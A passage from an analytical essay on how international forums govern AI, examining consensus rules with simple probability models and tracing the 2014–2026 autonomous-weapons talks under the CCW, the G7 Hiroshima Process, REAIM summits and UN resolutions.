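If each member of a group independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objects is about 93 per cent for seven members (0.99^7) and about 14 per cent for 193 (0.99^193). For the larger group to reach 93 per cent, each member's chance of objecting would have to be only about one in 2,700.

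| Chance that each member objects | 7 members | 128 members | 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 82% |

The second row helps explain why consensus more often weakens decisions than prevents them. If softer wording cuts each member's chance of objecting to 0.1 per cent, the chance of consensus rises by only 6 percentage points in a group of seven, but by 68 in a group of 193. Drafters in a large group therefore have a much stronger reason to soften the text.

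Real governments do not decide independently. If the 193 states formed ten blocs, and each bloc took a single position and had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, they would agree about 90 per cent of the time. But each bloc would first have to settle its own disagreements, so some of the difficulty would move to the blocs' internal meetings. Side-deals also help, because a reluctant government may drop its objection in return for aid or a concession on another subject. But a government that expects a reward for giving way has a reason to object to texts it would otherwise accept.

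Objections also tend to come from the same few states. Suppose three members each independently have a 50 per cent chance of objecting and no one else ever objects. The group would then reach consensus one time in eight, whether it had seven members or 193. A small forum would do better only if it excluded at least one of the three. The United States, which has blocked or weakened several texts on AI, belongs to both the G7 and the UN.

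### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. In their account, the best rule minimizes the sum of two costs. The first is the external cost a member bears when the others decide something that hurts it. This cost shrinks as the required majority grows, and disappears when everyone must agree. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because the last holdouts can demand the most.

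The answer therefore depends on the subject, as a comparison with invented numbers shows. The numbers are the costs one state expects to bear.

| Rule | Cost of reaching a decision | External cost of a recommendation | Total | External cost of a binding limit on weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 5 | 15 | 200 | 210 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 3 | 23 | 100 | 120 |
| Everyone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

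A simple majority serves a state best for recommendations, which it may ignore, but it would rather wait for all states to agree on a binding limit on weapons. Governments roughly follow this pattern, letting the General Assembly vote on recommendations but insisting on consensus in many arms talks.

Critics such as the political scientist Douglas Rae replied that a group can also harm its members by failing to act. If the state in the example expected consensus to fail often enough to add 50 points of harm from unregulated weapons, its total losses would be 130 points under consensus and lower under a two-thirds rule. A country that fears other people's AI more than it values its own freedom to develop AI might well reason this way.

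Buchanan and Tullock were also writing about citizens, whom a law binds even if they voted against it. A treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. An outvoted government may face criticism, and allies that have joined may press it to follow, but it can legally stay out. The external cost of a treaty is therefore lower than the comparison with domestic law suggests, and consensus is less necessary.

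### How strong states use an equal rule

The legal scholar Richard Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, found that consensus in world trade talks mostly concealed the power of strong countries. Steinberg studied the GATT and its successor, the WTO, where members formally decide as equals and the smallest can block as easily as the largest. This appears to protect weak countries, but the United States and the European Community could shape the final packages because other countries needed access to their markets.

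The end of the Uruguay Round is the clearest case. The two trading powers left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, whose agreements came as a single package. Any country that stayed outside would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Developing countries therefore accepted rules on patents and services that many had resisted for years. Nobody formally objected, so the outcome was a consensus. Steinberg calls the procedure "organized hypocrisy", but argues that it helped strong states learn what others would tolerate and made the result look more legitimate.

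A country that relies on American chips or Chinese loans might keep quiet about AI rules for the same reason. But powerful countries' bargaining power has limits. At the WTO's 2003 meeting in Cancún, developing countries refused to start talks on investment and other new subjects, and the meeting collapsed.

The best statistical evidence on decision rules comes from *Decision-making in international organizations* (2022), by Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren. They measured the performance of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 by the yearly growth in each one's policy output. They then estimated how performance varied with majority voting, the powers states had delegated to the organisation's own institutions, and access for outsiders such as campaign groups and companies.

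Organisations that made more use of majority voting tended to perform better. Access for outsiders helped more where majority voting was stronger, and delegation helped more where outsiders had more access. This may be because outsiders bring proposals, but a body can act on a contested proposal only if a few objections cannot block it. The Dialogue admits many outside groups but has no power to adopt rules by vote, so on this evidence it may gain little from including them.

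The study has two important limits. It counts output, but a body that votes could produce many decisions that its members ignore. States may also accept majority voting mainly where they already agree. If so, some of the better performance comes from that agreement rather than the voting rule.

### Autonomous weapons: a decade of talks

The longest test of consensus on a use of AI has been the talks on weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its five protocols each cover one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and the parties adopted the most recent in 2003. The parties decide by consensus. The UN hosts their meetings, but the treaty is separate from the General Assembly.

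Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and an expert group made up of government delegations took over in 2017. The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, but at their 2021 review conference they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, as chair, drafted a text and revised it after each round. By September 2025, 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

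In the meantime, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. The United States supported both but voted against the next one in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

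The large majority in the Assembly thus voted to send the question back to a forum where either the United States or Russia could block it alone, although it could have voted to start negotiations under the Assembly itself. Many of these governments evidently thought a treaty without the main military powers would be worth much less.

The expert group had finished its work in early September. Most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomats interviewed for *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war already apply. Russia, India and Turkey shared this view. The United States also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. One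 diplomat saw this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. The lobbying also fits Steinberg's account, since few countries have the means to lobby six others during a week of talks.

The group did adopt a report by consensus, including a definition of the weapons. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, but the final version refers to a combination "operating together". The chair chose this wording because delegations interpreted the older terms in different ways. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, argues that the new wording may cover much more. A sensor that sends data to several weapons could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can help select a target. Governments could all accept the phrase partly because they had not settled what it covers, and Sari expects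 the dispute to return in negotiations. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful, concluding in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but gave governments enough to start negotiating.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. Governments had put forward several plans.

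| Supporters | Legal form | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 |
| The Peruvian diplomat chairing the committee | Binding protocol | 30 days of talks over 2027 and 2028 |
| Britain, France and Germany | Left open | Not specified |
| United States | Non-binding | Five years |

Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) describes the first plan, and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the positions of the United States and the three European countries. Israel also opposed binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous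 weapons* (2026). If all 98 were parties to the treaty, they made up more than three quarters of its parties.

Russia first used the consensus rule in a dispute about who could speak. The European Union attends as an observer and had often condemned the invasion of Ukraine when it spoke. In the week before the review conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two other CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Both meetings ended without an agenda, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. The United States, which sided with Russia on the weapons themselves, objected to these conditions. Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day. The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can hold up talks on one subject to gain leverage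 on another.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the final two days. On Thursday evening it still included the proposal to negotiate a protocol, but the proposal's main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a vaguer "framework protocol" replaced it. During the night the majority offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and then one whose legal status was open. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

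The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The timetable came from the Peruvian chair, and leaving the legal form open was the European compromise. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but the gain is small for three years of work. Russia and the United States can each block the next step too.

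It is hard to say how much Russia and the United States each contributed to the softer outcome. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russia, while Ziegler's summary singles out American opposition. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, blames both. Because Russia kept objecting to the word "negotiate" until the end, the United States never had to say publicly whether it would have accepted the word.

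### Refusals in smaller forums

The G7 has had the same problem with far fewer members. In March 2020 its foreign ministers ended a meeting on the coronavirus without a joint statement, because the United States wanted the text to say "Wuhan virus" and the others refused. At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders issued no overall communiqué. They agreed on shorter statements about particular subjects, including AI, but not about the war in Ukraine.

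When one member of a small group refuses to agree, the group can still issue a strong text by naming that member as an exception. In 2017 the G7 recorded in its communiqué that the United States was "not in a position to join the consensus" on climate change, while the other six members reaffirmed their commitment to the Paris Agreement. This kept the text strong but made the disagreement public. A forum of 193 members could do the same, but the list of exceptions might become very long.

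The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 used a looser procedure, letting each government decide whether to sign the closing statement. About sixty countries and organisations signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A tougher passage on security might have won over Britain without addressing the American objection.

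The refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the Paris statement did not block it, so this was not a failure of consensus in the strict sense. When states can choose whether to sign a text, a single objector cannot stop the majority, but the text may not include the participants who matter most. The Paris statement lacked the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers. Britain's absence was also awkward because it had started the summit series.

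### Whether consensus keeps powerful states on board

Defenders of consensus argue that an outvoted power will ignore the result. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and Israel rejected would not cover some of the armies most likely to use such weapons. Others would accept a treaty with that gap. Løvold reports that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a process outside the CCW, on the model of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Governments have gone around a blocked forum before, and those cases offer a test of the defenders' prediction.

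In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India carried out nuclear tests in 1998, as defenders of consensus would have predicted. The treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. Yet in the twenty years after the vote, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. It is hard to credit the treaty with much of this restraint, because states had other reasons not to test, such as computer simulation and the end of the Cold War.

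The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, fits the prediction less well. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, but within days the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The votes of China and the United States were a poor guide to what they did later. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

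The mine ban is the best evidence for defenders of consensus. Its negotiators could decide by a two-thirds majority, and they refused the exceptions that the United States wanted. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia has since laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. A power that stays out of a treaty can thus weaken it among the states that joined. Still, the ban has lasted for more than twenty-five years in most of the world, and a consensus forum would probably not have produced it.

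Consent does not guarantee lasting support either. The United States accepted the Panel's creation but opposed the appointment of its members six months later. Governments readily accept a text that requires little of them, so the fact that they didn't object is weak evidence of how they will treat it later.

The defence of consensus is stronger for some AI rules than for others, depending on their purpose. A limit on the largest training runs would achieve very little without the United States and China, so it is worth waiting a long time and accepting some weaker wording to get their agreement. Rules on reporting incidents or on governments' own use of AI could help the countries that adopt them even if both powers refused. A consensus requirement treats both kinds of rule the same way. It also gives a state with no data centres the same power to block a training limit as the United States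 or China.

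## How small and universal forums can work together

Governments have tried three ways of combining small and universal forums on AI. A small group can adopt a rule and then invite other countries to accept it. It can also draft a text and ask the UN to adopt it. Or the forums can divide the work, with each keeping the tasks it does best.

### Widening the Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima Process Friends Group began in May 2024 as a voluntary group of countries that support "the spirit" of the G7's work on advanced AI. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) put the total at 66 when members met in Tokyo in March 2026, about a third as many members as the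 UN has.

Most of the countries that joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had no say in the principles or code of conduct, because the G7 had finished both by December 2023, five months before the group existed. The group's action plan for 2026 includes voluntary workshops, training courses and shared studies, but no procedure for proposing changes to the code (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

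Members have more influence over how people apply the code. Singapore and Japan are working out how it corresponds to the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and Thailand planned a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit and collect Southeast Asian views on it. Officials who help decide which local practices comply with the code have some power even if its wording never changes. But the effort is limited. The plan names only three leaders for a study of how the code fits with other rules, and one of them is a school: Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media authority and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

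The G7 could give the newcomers a vote on the next version of the code, but that would make agreement less likely. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, as in the earlier example, the chance that nobody objects falls from 93 per cent with seven members to about 52 per cent with 66. Consulting the Friends Group without giving each member a veto would avoid most of that reduction.

According to the theory of starting small, latecomers will accept a demanding rule that the founders have already tried. Governments could join the Friends Group without accepting any obligation, so its size shows little more than goodwill towards the G7's project. A better measure would be how many of these governments persuade their own AI companies to report under the code.

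### Drafting outside the UN: the military AI summits

Before 2024, governments discussed military AI in several small groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. One was a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began with South Korea in 2023. The two countries then took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on it in December 2024. The resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts" to deal with the risks. The United States voted for the resolution and Russia voted against it.

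The two sponsors returned a year later with a second resolution. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records the Dutch delegate's presentation. The sponsors had worked with a core group from several regions and held open consultations, and 63 states had co-sponsored the resolution. The delegate promised a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. The main new request was a three-day meeting in Geneva, open to every state, which the Secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

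Far fewer countries have endorsed the latest summit's document. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, REAIM (2026) declared that the responsible use of military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, about thirty of them European and four African. The United States and China are not on the list, although China did not oppose the Assembly's resolution or abstain on it.

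The UN therefore gave the subject a much wider audience, but voting for three days of talks is easier than endorsing a text on how armies should use AI. The Assembly took up the summits' subject and some of their vocabulary but did not adopt their documents, so this is a weaker example of smaller forums drafting for the UN than it first appears.

Some governments objected even to the resolution's vocabulary. Russia's delegate called the resolution an attempt to promote "an exclusively Western approach" based on "responsible use", a concept the delegate said had no basis in the laws of war. Iran found the concept ambiguous and restrictive. Russia also complained that the text promoted forums that leave countries out, above all the REAIM summits. But when the committee voted separately on the two paragraphs Russia had objected to on these grounds, no state voted against either, though ten abstained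 on one and seven on the other.

The loss of American support was more serious. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the second resolution, warning that it risked starting down the path to global governance. The United States then stayed away from the Geneva meeting in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals there ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge. Participants agreed on none of these, though most wanted more talks. A third Dutch and Korean resolution passed that autumn, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

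Taking the subject to the UN may have hardened American opposition, given the reason the United States gave. But the United States is also missing from the list of countries that endorsed the A Coruña document, which came from a smaller forum, so moving the work back out of the UN would probably not be enough to regain American support.

### Dividing the work: two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. The report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and Britain hosted its staff. The UN, the European Union, the OECD and about thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report before becoming co-chair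 of the UN Panel.

Both groups of scientists avoid recommending policy, but they differ in scope and in whom they answer to. The Panel also covers the benefits of AI and its effects on societies, and its members are chosen by a vote open to all 193 states. An obvious way to divide the work would be for the Safety Report to examine the technical evidence in detail and for the Panel to use that work in assessing what AI means for countries at every level of income. In practice the two overlap, because the Panel's preliminary report also emphasized the most advanced systems.

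Bengio's two roles make this kind of cooperation easier. He knows which questions the Safety Report has already covered, so the Panel need not spend its small budget on them. But governments may then mistake agreement between the two reports for independent confirmation. Suppose each report has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a danger. The chance that both overlook it is 1 per cent if the teams work independently, but 10 per cent if the second team relies entirely on the first. The Panel's other 39 members make complete reliance unlikely, but a government that distrusts one report because of its choice of topics would have some reason to distrust the other.

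The talks on autonomous weapons have produced a clearer division of labour between forums, partly by accident. In May 2025, delegates from 96 states discussed these weapons at the General Assembly in New York, in addition to the CCW talks in Geneva. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that because the Geneva talks concentrate on the laws of war, many governments welcomed New York as a place to raise other dangers, such as police use of the weapons or their spread to armed groups. Some governments also preferred the Assembly because every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. Most still wanted the CCW to remain the main forum.

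### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the best-known analysis of whether to concentrate this work in one institution. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade, for example, is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

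A central body can stop rules from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and for years no authority above the ozone and climate treaties could resolve the conflict. Centralisation also saves money, because governments attend fewer meetings and the bodies need not each hire scarce specialists in machine learning. Cihon and colleagues expected scattered governance to make it harder for poorer countries and campaign groups to take part. Natorski found a similar pattern by 2025, with many AI frameworks but few states continuously active in the most important ones.

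Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The number of parties was not the only cause, because the later talks covered far more subjects. Central bodies can also fail badly when circumstances change. A patchwork of forums collapses only if all its parts fail together, whereas the failure of a single central body could discredit later attempts. A central body that survived without achieving anything could stand in the way of a better one. Cihon and colleagues consider being locked into a bad design worse than fragmentation.

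A single institution gives companies one target to lobby, but a patchwork of forums favours whoever can afford to send people to every meeting. Forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the forum most likely to give it the result it wants, also favours those with more resources. Rich countries opposed letting the UN's trade and development conference handle intellectual property, and moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, since other countries find it hard to do without American participation.

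Changing forums can also rescue a project. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it in the G7 the following year. Its supporters continued the talks at the OECD.

Cihon and colleagues left the choice between the two models open and advised researchers to watch whether the scattered bodies contradict each other, cooperate, or fill gaps without being told to. More recent writers tend to treat fragmentation as a fact. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues that the debate shifted in 2025 from an ideal of coherence to "the reality of regulatory fragmentation". At the UN in September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw three kinds of effort under way at the same time: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China channel for AI incidents and the UN's universal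 processes.

The patchwork of forums in 2026 cooperates fairly well by the standards that Cihon and colleagues proposed. The OECD runs the reporting for the G7, and the UN Development Programme is a partner of the Friends Group. Few rules directly contradict each other yet, mainly because most are voluntary and a company can follow several at once. Binding rules would be harder to combine. If one forum required developers to share details of a dangerous flaw with every government and another required them to keep it secret until they had fixed it, a company could not obey both.

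The record on filling gaps is worse. The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue may not discuss, to the Assembly, and the United States and China set up their incident channel on their own. But no forum has taken on the inspection of data centres. This is consistent with forums and governments choosing easy tasks first. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that few experts were studying how rivalry between states would limit AI institutions, and rivalry matters most for inspection. A central body would not obviously do better, because the United States and China would still have to let its inspectors in.

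### When other states accept a small group's work

A few UN votes give some idea of when members welcome a text that others have prepared. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft's content looks mild, as it affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together and dealt with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union called the draft an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had started. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

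The Dutch and Korean resolution had more than twice as many supporters as Russia's draft, although it dealt with military AI, the more sensitive subject. Its sponsors had consulted widely and left the outcome open. Russia's unpopularity since its invasion of Ukraine probably also lost its draft some votes, so procedure does not explain the whole difference. Russia also introduced its draft alone rather than on behalf of an established small forum.

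Countries object to endorsing documents they did not help write, whether rich or poor countries wrote them. In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee to include a paragraph in a resolution referring to the final document of the movement's summit in Kampala. Israel did not mind a mention of the summit but objected to citing the document, saying that many UN members had taken no part in writing it and did not agree with it. The paragraph passed by 112 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, while the resolution as a whole passed by 172 to 1, with one abstention.

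A small group is therefore more likely to succeed if it asks the UN to take note of its work and begin a discussion than if it asks for an endorsement. It helps to have sponsors from several regions and to let other governments change the text before it is final. States are more likely to resist a draft that treats the group's own terms as settled or decides something they expected to negotiate elsewhere. Inviting poorer countries also does little if they cannot pay to attend. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

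These conditions are easiest to meet when a text requires little, and no small group has yet brought the Assembly an AI rule that would be burdensome to follow. To get the UN to adopt the Hiroshima code, the G7 would probably have to let other governments renegotiate some of the code's eleven actions for developers. Those negotiations could start in the Friends Group, where 66 members could find out which actions the others would accept before the Assembly's 193 members voted.
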